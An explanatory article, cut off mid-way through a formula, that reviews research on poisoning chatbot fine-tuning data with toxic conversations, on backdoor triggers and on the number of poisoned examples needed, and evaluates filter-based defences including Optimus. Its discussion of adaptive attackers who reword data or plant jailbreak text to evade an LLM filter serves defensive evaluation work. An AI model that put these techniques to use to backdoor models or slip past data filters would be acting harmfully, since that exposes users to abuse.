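# Evaluating Fine-Tuned Chat Models Against Adaptive Toxicity Injection and Jailbreak Attacks

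## Chat models fine-tuned on untrusted conversations, and how they turn toxic

A chat model, or chatbot, is a language model that replies to people in conversation. Developers usually start with a base model, already trained on a very large body of text, and train it further on a smaller collection of conversations that suits their purpose, such as customer support or companionship. This further training is called fine-tuning, and Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI sell it as a service.

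A chat model fine-tuned on conversations that contain insults, threats or contempt can learn to treat its own users the same way. Planting such conversations on purpose to cause this is called toxicity injection. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu et al., 2023) tests the attack on two chatbots and then against the defences that existed at the time. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi et al., 2026) introduces a new defence of the same name and tests it against several attacks. The two papers share five authors, so neither is a fully independent check on the other.

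### How fine-tuning works

The unit of training data is the context-response pair. The context is the last few turns of a conversation, and the response is the turn that comes next. During fine-tuning the model reads the context and has to predict the response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a context c and a response made of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this sum as large as possible:

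L(θ) = Σₜ log M_θ(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here M_θ is the probability that the model gives to each correct token, given the context c and the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of whatever response is in the data, whether it is kind or cruel. Because the probability depends on c, the model learns when to give a reply as well as what to say, so an attacker can aim to make it toxic everywhere or only after a particular phrase.

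Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the base model, which takes a lot of memory and computation when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common alternative that needs less. It freezes the original parameters and learns a small correction to them. For each weight matrix W it adapts, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 524,000, or 3% as many.

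Cheruvu and colleagues used full fine-tuning on two small models, BART (140 million parameters) and BlenderBot (400 million), and a memory-saving form of LoRA on LLaMA-2-Chat (7 billion), which Meta had already trained to be safe. All three learned to give toxic replies, even though LoRA kept LLaMA-2-Chat's original weights frozen.

### How toxic conversations get into the data

Cheruvu and colleagues list five routes:

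- An attacker puts together a poisoned dataset and shares it on a public repository such as Hugging Face, where developers download it.
- An attacker posts toxic exchanges on forums or portals, and a developer later scrapes those pages for training data.
- A developer buys or borrows data from a third party, and the third party has poisoned it.
- Malicious users talk to a deployed chatbot whose owner retrains it on its conversations.
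- Nobody intends anything. The developer collects conversations from a site such as Reddit, and some of them are toxic.

Toxic examples can enter the training data by accident, without an attacker. A defence has to handle these as well as planted ones, and the developer usually can't tell which are which.

Attackers have the least control when they work through malicious users, whose messages reach the model through dialog-based learning. This is the periodic retraining of a deployed chatbot on its recent conversations with users, which keeps the model up to date without the expense of collecting and checking a new dataset each time. Weeks and colleagues simulated one such cycle with 24,000 conversation threads of ten turns each, using other chatbots to play the ordinary users. They split the threads into pairs of context and response, with the previous three turns as the context. They then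 discarded every pair whose response came from the chatbot itself, since a model that trains on its own output reinforces its own mistakes. That left 120,000 pairs, five from each thread.

This sensible rule also lets users make the chatbot toxic, because the model learns to imitate what they write. It learns politeness from polite users, but when a user answers an innocent remark with abuse, the exchange becomes a training example in which abuse is the correct reply.

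The attacker writes only one side of the conversation. They can't choose what the chatbot says, although its turns form part of the context, and they have no control over conversations that involve only honest users. Someone who publishes a ready-made dataset has neither limit, because they write both the context and the responses, so results from one setting may not hold in the other.

The usual historical example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft promised at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked with it (Fortune, 2016). Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. On the company's blog, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" and took full responsibility for not foreseeing it (quoted in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, 2016).

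Weeks and colleagues treat Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real case of toxicity injection through dialog-based learning, but the evidence for that is weaker than Tay's fame suggests. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter, Microsoft found that Tay would repeat a user's message if the user wrote "repeat after me". Tay could produce toxic messages this way without any retraining, and Microsoft published little about which of its messages were learned and which were only repeated. The case does show that hostile users arrive quickly and in large numbers.

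Chat providers mostly do train on conversations from consumer accounts. King, Klyman and colleagues read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI states in its help page *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that they could now allow training on their chats and coding sessions. GitHub began training on data from individual plans of its coding assistant Copilot in April 2026, also with an opt-out, as The Decoder reported in *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* (2026). In November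 2026, the training setting was still on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts and for adult users of Google's Gemini, according to Infobae's *Cómo evitar que ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini usen tus conversaciones* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic exclude business and API traffic from training unless the customer agrees otherwise.

The opt-outs protect privacy and do nothing against poisoning, since an attacker simply leaves the setting on.

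But these companies may not practise dialog-based learning in the form Weeks and colleagues simulated. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes human reviewers who judge whether a reply was inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, in which case the reviewer, not the user, writes the text to imitate. OpenAI mentions steps to reduce personal information but doesn't explain how a conversation becomes a training example. Text from strangers does reach the training process at the largest providers, but outsiders can't tell how much of it is used as the response in a training example, or what checks it goes through first.

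### What counts as a toxic reply, and how to count them

Cheruvu and colleagues call a chatbot toxic if its replies, read in the context of the last few turns, could harm or distress the user. The earlier turns are essential because a bare "yes" is harmless after a question about opening hours but toxic after a message asking whether some ethnic group deserves a beating. No list of forbidden words will catch the toxic "yes", which they call toxicity agreement. They also test two other kinds of reply that are hard to spot out of context: biased opinion, where the chatbot stereotypes a person or group, and risk ignorance, where it misses signs of the user's emotional state, such as a hint of self-harm.

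Nobody can read every pair in a large dataset or every reply in a large test, so defenders and testers use toxicity classifiers, programs that label text as toxic or not. A classifier is called a filter when the defender uses it to find toxic examples or replies, and an evaluation classifier when the tester uses it to score the finished chatbot. Three metrics describe how well either kind works.

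Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 pairs, 100 of them toxic. A filter flags 80 pairs, of which 60 are toxic and 20 harmless.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly toxic: 60 of 80, or 75%.
- **Recall** is the share of truly toxic items that the classifier flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags by mistake: 20 of 900, or about 2.2%.

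A developer who deletes everything flagged will train on 920 pairs, and 40 of those are toxic.

Precision, unlike recall and the false positive rate, also depends on how common toxicity is. If only 10 of the 1,000 pairs were toxic, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 6 of them and flag 22 harmless pairs, so its precision would fall to about 21%. Precision measured on a test set that is half toxic is therefore a poor estimate of precision on a dataset that is 1% toxic.

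A toxicity filter can also have high precision but poor recall. Cheruvu and colleagues ran Perspective API, a widely used moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, on 2,200 toxic pairs of the context-dependent kinds and 2,200 harmless ones. Its precision was 99.84% and its false positive rate 0.09%, so its flags were almost always right, but its recall was 55.86%. It caught fewer than one in five of the risk ignorance pairs. Low recall is the main concern when filtering training data, because the model learns from whatever the filter lets through. False positives also matter, because they remove harmless conversation that the chatbot needed to learn from.

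The main measure of an attack's success is the response toxicity rate, or RTR. The tester gives the fine-tuned chatbot a set of test contexts, collects one reply to each, and runs the evaluation classifier over the replies:

RTR = 100 × (contexts whose reply the classifier flags) / (all test contexts)

If the evaluation classifier flags 44 replies to 1,000 contexts as toxic, the RTR is 4.4%. This is the rate of flagged replies, which can differ from the true rate of toxic replies because the classifier makes errors.

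An RTR means little unless the reader knows which contexts were used to measure it. Both research groups used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 toxic contexts and scored the two sets separately, because a chatbot that responds civilly to harmless contexts may still respond toxically to toxic ones. Testing for a hidden trigger phrase also requires a separate set of harmless contexts with the phrase inserted. Averaging the results across these sets would hide the difference in behavior that the attacker intended.

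### Who the attacker is

Researchers in this field use "attacker" to mean three different kinds of adversary, and a defence that stops one may be useless against another.

The attacker considered here only supplies data, by writing some of the conversations in the training set. The defender keeps control of the training code, settings, hardware and finished model. Cheruvu and colleagues state this as an assumption of their defence.

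An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning run is in a much stronger position. They might download an open model and train it on toxic data, leaving out any filter. Defences for that case try to make the base model resistant to harmful training in advance. Cheruvu and colleagues left two of these defences, Booster and Vaccine, out of their comparison partly because they address this different threat.

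Some attackers only send prompts to a finished model, and most public discussion of jailbreaks is about them. Their prompts don't change the model's parameters, and the toxic reply normally goes to the person who asked for it. For that reason, Weeks and colleagues doubt that such prompting shows how ordinary users come to harm, whereas planted data affects people who did nothing to provoke the chatbot. An attacker can also do both, for example by planting a trigger phrase through the training data and later typing it into a group chat, where everyone sees the reply.

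An attacker who supplies only data has three types of attack available. Plain toxicity injection adds toxic conversations unchanged, either to raise the RTR on any input (an indiscriminate attack) or to produce toxic replies only when a trigger phrase appears (a backdoor attack). Adversarial rewording changes the wording of those conversations so that a filter classifies them as harmless but a human reader still finds them toxic. The third type adds jailbreak text, which is written or optimised to make a language model disregard its safety training or its instructions. The attacker places this text in the training data to target a language model that the defender uses to inspect or repair that data.

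Rewording and jailbreak text only make sense for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence fully or in part and shapes the attack to get past it. How much the attacker knows varies widely between experiments. Weeks and colleagues gave their attacker no access to the defender's classifier, so the attacker practised on a public one and hoped that whatever fooled it would also fool the defender's. Cheruvu and colleagues gave the attacker the defender's exact classifier in some tests. Even then, the attacker could change only the text of the poisoned pairs, such as by appending words to a toxic example, and couldn't alter the classifier's instructions.

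## Running a toxicity injection attack and its comparison runs

Chatbots give some toxic replies even when nobody has attacked them, and a defence can change the replies of a model that nobody has poisoned. An RTR measured after an attack mixes these effects together. To separate them, an evaluator fine-tunes the same base model under four conditions:

- No attack and no defence. The training data is harmless, and the resulting RTR is the no-attack baseline.
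- Attack without defence. The data contains the planted conversations and the developer does nothing about them.
- Attack with defence. The data is the same, but the developer applies the defence.
- Defence without attack. The developer applies the defence to harmless data.

The training settings, test contexts and evaluation classifier stay the same throughout.

The effect of the attack is the rise in RTR from the no-attack baseline to the undefended attack. If that rise is small, the attack failed, and a low RTR with the defence on is not evidence that the defence works. The fall in RTR from the undefended to the defended attack measures how much toxicity the defence removes. Whether that is enough depends on the chosen threshold, which Cheruvu and colleagues set at the no-attack baseline or lower.

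A run with the defence but no attack is easy to leave out. Weeks and colleagues have no such run because they tested their defences only on heavily poisoned data. Cheruvu and colleagues did one for LLaMA-2-Chat. On clean data, Optimus lowered the RTR from 8.8% to 6.7% in one test and from 13.1% to 6.4% in another, even though there was no planted toxicity to remove. This is probably because the filter flagged a few harmless pairs by mistake, and training on polite replacements for them suppressed toxicity already in the base model. The baseline with no attack and no defence is therefore a lenient standard for Optimus. In the second test, a defended chatbot with an RTR of 10% would fall below the 13.1% baseline but still be more toxic than the same model trained with Optimus on clean data, at 6.4%.

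Each condition needs several training trials because the random selection and order of training conversations affect the result. In one of the backdoor attacks described below, Weeks and colleagues measured an average RTR of 7.44% over five trials, with a standard deviation of 11.11 points, so at least one trial must have exceeded 20%. An evaluator who ran only one trial could have reported either a working attack or a complete failure.

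The choice of which data to redraw for each trial also matters. Weeks and colleagues drew a new random half of their conversation pairs each time. Cheruvu and colleagues ran three trials and redrew only the harmless pairs, so the spread between their trials doesn't include variation from which toxic examples the attacker planted.

### Poisoning a chatbot through its users

Weeks and colleagues had software play the users in conversations with the chatbots they meant to poison. No existing dataset would do because they needed conversations with those particular chatbots, and hiring people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

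They chose two victims. DD-BART is the small BART model after fine-tuning on DailyDialog, a set of 13,118 conversations from websites for learners of English. The other victim is the 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, which Meta had already fine-tuned on conversations picked for empathy, personality, knowledge and engagement. One attack on either of them goes as follows:

1. A thread opens with a line from PersonaChat, a harmless dataset in which paid volunteers chat in assigned personas. The victim and a second chatbot, which plays the ordinary users, then take turns. A larger BlenderBot played the users for DD-BART, and another copy of the 400-million-parameter model played them for BlenderBot.
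2. In a chosen percentage of the threads, a malicious agent joins on the user side and writes toxic messages.
3. For each of five trials, the experimenters draw 60,000 of the resulting 120,000 context-response pairs at random and fine-tune the victim on them for six epochs (complete passes through the data).
4. They give each fine-tuned chatbot 1,000 clean contexts from PersonaChat and 1,000 toxic contexts from Reddit, and average the RTR over the trials.

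For the toxic contexts, Weeks and colleagues kept only Reddit threads in which a toxic comment had drawn a toxic reply, to make the chatbot as likely as possible to respond with toxicity. The RTR on toxic contexts therefore measures how the chatbot responds to unusual provocation, rather than to a fair sample of rude messages.

The malicious agent needs varied messages, since a developer can catch a single repeated insult by removing duplicates. Weeks and colleagues compared three ways to get them. TData picks messages at random from 1,351 abusive tweets, regardless of the conversation. TBot is a toxic chatbot built by fine-tuning BART on 249,000 highly toxic Reddit exchanges. It still answered clean messages toxically only about 40% of the time, so they had it write several candidates and kept the most toxic. PE-TBot needs no training. It prompts an existing language model, GPT-J, with an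 instruction, one example and the latest turn of the conversation, and also uses a filter to select toxic output.

In the indiscriminate attack, the agent sends a toxic message on every turn. The backdoor attack takes two of the agent's turns: it sends a harmless message containing a trigger word, then replies to the chatbot's answer with abuse. Because the context covers the last three turns, the training pair has the trigger in its context and the abuse as its response. The triggers were ordinary English words that rarely occur in PersonaChat.

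### How much toxicity the attacks produced

The table gives the RTR for the indiscriminate attack, with clean contexts before the slash and toxic contexts after it. The injection rate is the percentage of threads with at least one toxic message.

| Victim and source of messages | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, TData | 0 / 0.64 | 0.08 / 13.78 | 0.58 / 27.94 | 1.52 / 38.16 |
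| DD-BART, TBot | 0 / 0.64 | 0.12 / 9.58 | 3.42 / 37.80 | 21.98 / 60.52 |
| DD-BART, PE-TBot | 0 / 0.64 | 0.06 / 13.60 | 1.30 / 17.58 | 1.96 / 31.34 |
| BlenderBot, TData | 0.04 / 0.58 | 0.10 / 4.62 | 0.28 / 24.90 | 0.56 / 36.94 |
| BlenderBot, TBot | 0.04 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 4.64 | 2.66 / 24.38 | 7.60 / 40.06 |
| BlenderBot, PE-TBot | 0.04 / 0.58 | 0.20 / 4.74 | 0.62 / 31.78 | 1.92 / 43.22 |

At an injection rate of 1%, clean contexts were almost unaffected, but DD-BART's rate of toxic replies in toxic contexts rose from 0.64% to as much as 13.78%. This is partly because, when the agent in a poisoned thread is abusive at every turn, only its first message follows harmless turns, and each later one has earlier abuse in its context. The training data therefore pairs toxic contexts with toxic replies fairly consistently and harmless contexts nearly always with polite ones, so a toxic context works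 rather like a trigger, even though the attacker didn't have to choose one.

TBot was by far the best source for making a chatbot toxic towards polite users. Weeks and colleagues suggest that its messages are easier to learn because they fit the conversation better. This can't be the whole explanation, since PE-TBot also responded to the conversation and reached only 1.96% on DD-BART, hardly more than the random tweets. The measurement may also favour TBot, because every exchange used to train it had scored above 99% on the same classifier that later computed the RTR. A victim that imitates TBot may therefore produce the sort of abuse that this classifier detects best.

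For the backdoor attack, the figure after the slash is the RTR on clean contexts with the trigger word inserted. TBot-S is a version of TBot trained on a smaller set of 30,000 toxic exchanges, which makes it repeat itself more.

| Victim and source of messages | 0% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-BART, TBot | 0 / not measured | 0.08 / 0.10 | 1.30 / 74.82 | 3.28 / 89.62 |
| DD-BART, TBot-S | 0 / not measured | 0.02 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 81.56 | 0.30 / 97.02 |
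| BlenderBot, TBot | 0.04 / not measured | 0 / 0.34 | 0.34 / 6.48 | 0.36 / 2.18 |
| BlenderBot, TBot-S | 0.04 / not measured | 0.08 / 7.44 | 0.56 / 70.58 | 0.58 / 99.50 |

A complete no-attack run would also have included the trigger contexts, to rule out the possibility that the trigger word alone makes an unpoisoned model produce toxic responses. The omission hardly matters here because the effects are 70 points or more, but it would matter for a weak backdoor.

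A backdoored chatbot can seem civil when the trigger is absent. With TBot-S at a 30% injection rate, BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.58% of clean contexts and 99.50% of similar contexts containing the trigger. Still, Weeks and colleagues found backdoors harder to plant in chatbots than in text classifiers, where earlier attacks had succeeded over 99% of the time at a 10% injection rate.

### Why BlenderBot resisted more

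With TBot at 30%, BlenderBot's RTR on clean contexts was about a third of DD-BART's, and the TBot backdoor barely worked on it. Weeks and colleagues attribute this to the curated conversations Meta had trained it on. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and the two victims differ in other ways. BlenderBot is nearly three times as large, talked to different simulated users, and trained in batches of 128 pairs instead of DD-BART's 8. Over six epochs, BlenderBot had about 2,800 parameter updates and DD-BART had 45,000, although each of BlenderBot's updates used a higher learning rate.

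The base model's politeness slowed some of these attacks but did nothing against others. On toxic contexts, BlenderBot did worse than DD-BART against PE-TBot (43.22% versus 31.34%). TBot-S also planted a near-perfect backdoor in BlenderBot, although its messages were more repetitive, so a developer could spot them more easily.

### Planting ready-made pairs

For most of their tests, Cheruvu and colleagues added toxic pairs from published datasets directly to the training data instead of simulating conversations. This matches an attacker who writes both sides of the exchange. The harmless pairs again came from PersonaChat. The researchers made two kinds of poisoned dataset.

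The offensive dataset contains 40,000 pairs, 12,000 of them toxic, for an injection rate of 30%. Its toxic replies contain insults, threats, profanity and hate speech, some of it implied. The examples come from Reddit, from conversations in which crowd workers tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and from DiaSafety, a dataset of unsafe chatbot conversations.

The specialised dataset holds 22,000 pairs, 2,200 of them toxic, so its injection rate is 10%. The rate is lower because there weren't enough toxic examples to raise it. These examples all come from DiaSafety and cover the three context-dependent sub-categories: toxicity agreement (the largest), biased opinion and risk ignorance. Cheruvu and colleagues left out DiaSafety's two other classes, one because its data had never been released and the other because it deals only with bad medical advice.

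They fine-tuned three base models on each dataset. To avoid tailoring the training to the attack, they chose the settings on harmless data and kept them for every run. The RTR on toxic contexts, without any defence, was:

| Base model | Offensive, no attack | Offensive, 30% injected | Specialised, no attack | Specialised, 10% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 4.6 | 14.2 | 13.1 | 69.9 |
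| BART | 2.5 | 22.8 | 10.0 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 8.8 | 50.8 | 13.1 | 59.6 |

Meta's safety training gave LLaMA-2-Chat little protection. On the offensive data, it was more than twice as toxic as BART, a model with no safety training and a fiftieth of the parameters. BlenderBot was less toxic than BART on both datasets, which fits the earlier result, though the gap on the specialised data was modest.

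The specialised tests used a third of the injection rate, yet every model had a higher RTR. The kind of toxicity evidently matters a great deal, but its effect can't be quantified because each category had its own test contexts and evaluation classifier.

All these figures are for toxic contexts. On harmless ones the RTR stayed near zero even after the attack, unlike the 21.98% that TBot achieved on DD-BART. The models probably learned to be toxic only in toxic or troubling contexts because many of the planted replies came with such contexts, as they do by definition in toxicity agreement. Harmless contexts are therefore of almost no use for measuring whether a defence reduces toxicity, since the RTR there is already near zero.

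The no-attack baselines also differ widely between the two papers, at around 0.6% on toxic contexts in one and between 2.5% and 13.1% in the other. An RTR of 5% would be a sharp rise in the first setting and a success in most of the second. Results can also change when the same attack is rerun. Cheruvu and colleagues repeated one of the earlier attacks on DD-BART (an adapted version) with the original code and no defence, and measured 13.76% on clean contexts, compared with 18.74% for Weeks and colleagues. An evaluator testing a defence should therefore rerun the undefended attack rather than copy the figure from an earlier publication.

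### Two meanings of injection rate

The two papers calculate their 30% figures using different units. Weeks and colleagues count conversation threads with at least one toxic message, while Cheruvu and colleagues count context-response pairs, which are what the model trains on.

For the indiscriminate attack, the difference between counting threads and counting pairs may be small. Each thread gives five pairs, so if the agent is abusive at all five user turns, 30% of threads becomes 30% of pairs, or about 18,000 of the 60,000 in a trial. The number is lower if ordinary users take some of the turns. In the backdoor attack, only 40% of the agent's turns are abusive and another 40% are harmless messages that carry the trigger, so each thread has at most two toxic pairs. An injection rate of 30% then amounts to 12% of the pairs, and a rate of 1% amounts to 0.4%, or roughly 240 pairs. The 30% column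 of the backdoor results is therefore a better comparison for the other paper's 10% rate than the 10% column.

### Does the number of poisoned examples matter, or their share?

Both definitions express the attack as a percentage. Recent work on backdoors suggests that this may be the wrong unit.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor during pretraining, the first long stage of training on general text. The trigger made the model produce gibberish. They trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to backdoor every model, but inserting 100 was not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

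Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to toxicity injection. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed, and varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of harmless data separately, with five runs for each combination. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's service.

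Later experiments found the same pattern, but the number of poisoned examples needed varied. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a backdoor that removed the refusals of Llama models took hold at about 50 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a tool-using model secretly call a tool. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data. The behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) was even harder to plant. With 50,000 poisoned documents in pretraining, the trigger worked on about 1% of prompts after the later training stages. That experiment used one run per setting, and because the dataset size was fixed, the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together. The result is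 still a good reason not to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared at 0% and at 100%. They attribute this to contrast, since without clean examples the model does not learn to connect the odd behaviour with the name. They too found that a minimum number of poisoned examples was necessary. The effect may be weaker for toxicity, because abuse is visible in a toxic reply, while German is not visible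 in a list of numbers. But the same pattern appeared when the poisoned examples openly showed a model cheating on its tasks.

All of these experiments plant a behaviour that depends on a trigger or a special context, so the result may not hold for indiscriminate attacks and would need to be tested there. The training objective gives a reason for doubt. If nearly every context with the trigger has a toxic response, adding clean conversations without the trigger doesn't change what the model learns to do when the trigger appears. In an indiscriminate attack, harmless contexts are followed sometimes by abuse and sometimes by courtesy. Training raises the probability of both, so extra polite examples should pull the model back towards courtesy. This reasoning suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters for backdoors, while the share of poisoned examples matters for toxicity towards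 polite users.

The toxicity experiments can't separate the effect of the number of toxic pairs from the effect of their share. Weeks and colleagues trained on 60,000 pairs every time, so the number and the share always rose together. Cheruvu and colleagues used a single rate for each category.

### Choosing the injection rates

An evaluator can separate the effect of the number of toxic pairs from that of their share with a simple grid. The evaluator first keeps the harmless pairs fixed and plants, say, 50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 toxic ones, then keeps the toxic pairs fixed and uses ten times as many harmless ones. If the RTR holds up in the larger dataset, the number matters rather than the share, but if it falls, the share matters too. The report should give both figures, along with the number of epochs and the batch size. Epochs matter because a model that trains for six of them sees each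 planted pair six times. On batch size, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when these were packed densely into batches, and they suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters. BlenderBot's large batches may have protected it in this way.

Poisoning rates vary across studies. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), most work on backdoors assumes 5% or less, since an attacker who only supplies data usually can't control more, and higher rates serve as stress tests. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) allows 1%. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) compares 10%, 20% and 30% for a backdoor that makes Qwen3-8B toxic. It settles on 20% because the attack was weak at 10% and damaged normal behaviour too much at 30%.

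By these standards 30% is a stress test, but a defence that withstands it may still fail against a smaller attack. At low rates, a larger proportion of a filter's flags are mistakes, so a method like Optimus, which trains on what the filter has flagged, has fewer real examples of toxicity to learn from. A low rate can also still mean many toxic examples. If an attacker plants 2,500 toxic pairs in a dataset of 250,000, they make up only 1% of the data, but a filter that catches 90% of them still leaves 250, five times as many as the backdoor in *The 'Sure' Trap* needed.

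## Adding the defence and finding the parts that can be attacked

An attacker who knows a defence will aim at its weakest step, so an evaluator has to list the steps first. The vulnerable steps are those whose results depend on text the attacker wrote, such as a toxicity classifier that screens the training data. The learning rate isn't vulnerable in this way, because nothing the attacker writes can change it.

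The results in this section come from attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. An evaluator needs them as a baseline, because an adaptive attack succeeds only to the extent that it outperforms a plain one.

### Filters and control tokens

Weeks and colleagues tested three existing defences against accidental toxicity. All of them depend on a toxicity classifier.

The training-time filter runs a classifier over the context-response pairs before fine-tuning and deletes the pairs it flags. The researchers tried two classifiers. One was their own, a small language model (BERT) trained on labelled Wikipedia comments, and the other was Perspective API, which gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. At the recommended threshold of 0.9, Perspective caught only 17.3% of the toxicity, so they lowered the threshold to 0.5.

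The multi-level filter uses their own classifier twice, first on the training data and then on the finished chatbot's replies. The chatbot generates 20 candidate replies to each message, and the filter discards the ones it flags. If it flags all 20, the user gets the candidate with the lowest toxicity score, which may still be toxic.

ATCON, short for attribute conditioning, keeps the toxic pairs but labels them. The classifier sorts the pairs, and the developer puts a control token in front of each context, one for toxic pairs and another for clean ones. The model learns which kind of reply goes with each token. Once the chatbot is in use, the developer puts the clean token in front of every conversation. If the classifier misses a toxic pair, that pair gets the clean token, and the model learns to give toxic replies after it.

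The table shows the RTR at an injection rate of 30%. The indiscriminate attack used TBot's messages, and its two figures are for clean and toxic contexts. The backdoor attack used TBot against DD-BART and TBot-S against BlenderBot.

| Defence | DD-BART, indiscriminate | BlenderBot, indiscriminate | DD-BART, trigger | BlenderBot, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.98 / 60.52 | 7.60 / 40.06 | 89.62 | 99.50 |
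| Training-time filter, own classifier | 0 / 5.86 | 0 / 2.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Training-time filter, Perspective | 0.04 / 10.86 | 1.42 / 10.80 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Multi-level filter | 0 / 5.42 | 0.12 / 1.02 | 0 | 0 |
| ATCON | 0.08 / 6.62 | 0 / 2.06 | 0 | 0.04 |

Every defence almost eliminated the backdoor, but none brought the RTR on toxic contexts back to the no-attack baseline of about 0.6%. Even with the multi-level filter, DD-BART gave toxic replies more than eight times as often as it did without an attack.

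Weeks and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack needs. A filter that catches most of the poisoned pairs breaks the link between the trigger and the abuse, but a few surviving pairs are enough to sustain an indiscriminate attack. The DD-BART results fit this explanation well. Their own classifier had a recall of 96.67% on the planted text. If the indiscriminate attack produced 18,000 toxic pairs at a 30% injection rate, about 600 survived, or 1.4% of the remaining data. In the backdoor attack at the same rate, about 240 of 7,200 would have survived, as many as an undefended attacker plants at a 1% rate. At 1%, the undefended backdoor also hardly worked, while the indiscriminate attack still had a clear effect on toxic contexts.

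However, the test favoured their own classifier, because that classifier had also helped select TBot's training data and messages. This probably explains why its recall was 96.67% on the planted text but only 65.9% on ordinary test comments. A real attacker would not use the defender's filter to choose insults, so the higher RTRs with Perspective better indicate what a plain attack would achieve.

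When the training data was already checked, checking the replies too lowered DD-BART's RTR on toxic contexts only from 5.86% to 5.42%. This is odd, because the classifier that checked the replies also computed the RTR. With the same threshold for both, a toxic reply could get through only if all 20 candidates were toxic. Perhaps the candidates were nearly identical.

### How Optimus works

Optimus also begins with a filter, but its designers expected the filter to make mistakes and added three more steps to limit the damage.

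The filter exploits the fact that a safety-trained model tends to refuse when a conversation turns nasty. Optimus presents the context-response pair to such a model as a conversation between two users and asks whether it is safe to generate the next turn, yes or no. It doesn't use the model's written answer, because that can vary from one run to the next. Instead, it takes the log-probabilities that the model gives to the two words, ℓ_yes and ℓ_no, and converts them into a single probability:

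P(no) = exp(ℓ_no) / (exp(ℓ_yes) + exp(ℓ_no))

Optimus flags the pair as toxic if P(no) is above 0.5. For example, if the model gives "no" a probability of 3% and "yes" 1%, with the rest spread over other words, P(no) is 0.75 and the pair is flagged. The method needs no labelled examples of toxicity, so the developer doesn't have to guess what kind of abuse an attacker will plant.

Cheruvu and colleagues compared seven models in this role, and the safety-trained LLaMA-2-Chat models did best. The 13-billion-parameter version caught 85.80% of the offensive pairs, and the 7-billion version caught 83.21% of the specialised ones. The larger 70-billion version caught only 72.94% and 68.13%, respectively, and OpenAI's moderation service caught 55.27% and 64.36%. Recall also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across ten versions, the standard deviation of recall on offensive pairs was 7.77 points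 for the 13-billion model and 18.89 points for the 70-billion model.

On the specialised dataset, with a recall of 83.21% and a false positive rate of 2.83%, the filter would catch about 1,830 of the 2,200 toxic pairs, miss about 370 and flag about 560 harmless ones. Nearly a quarter of the flagged pairs would be harmless, even though the filter's precision was 96.74% on a test set that was half toxic.

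The next step replaces the response in every flagged pair and keeps the context. Cheruvu and colleagues call the new pairs healing data and make them in two ways. The canned version uses the same sentence whatever the context, an apology for not knowing what to say followed by thanks for talking. For the contextual version, LLaMA-2-Chat 13B reads the context without the toxic response and writes an empathetic and non-judgemental reply. This gives the attacker a new target, because the model that writes the reply has to read a context the attacker may have written.

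The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset as usual. Training weights every pair equally, including the toxic ones the filter missed.

The last step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on comparisons between a better and a worse answer. Each flagged pair supplies one comparison, with the replacement as the better answer and the original response as the worse one. Training looks for the chatbot π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

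J(π) = E_D [ log σ( β log( π(y_heal | x) / π_ref(y_heal | x) ) − β log( π(y_toxic | x) / π_ref(y_toxic | x) ) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- **x** is the context of a flagged pair, **y_heal** its replacement response and **y_toxic** its original one.
- **D** is the set of all these triples, and **E_D** is the average over them.
- **π(y | x)** is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the response y after the context x.
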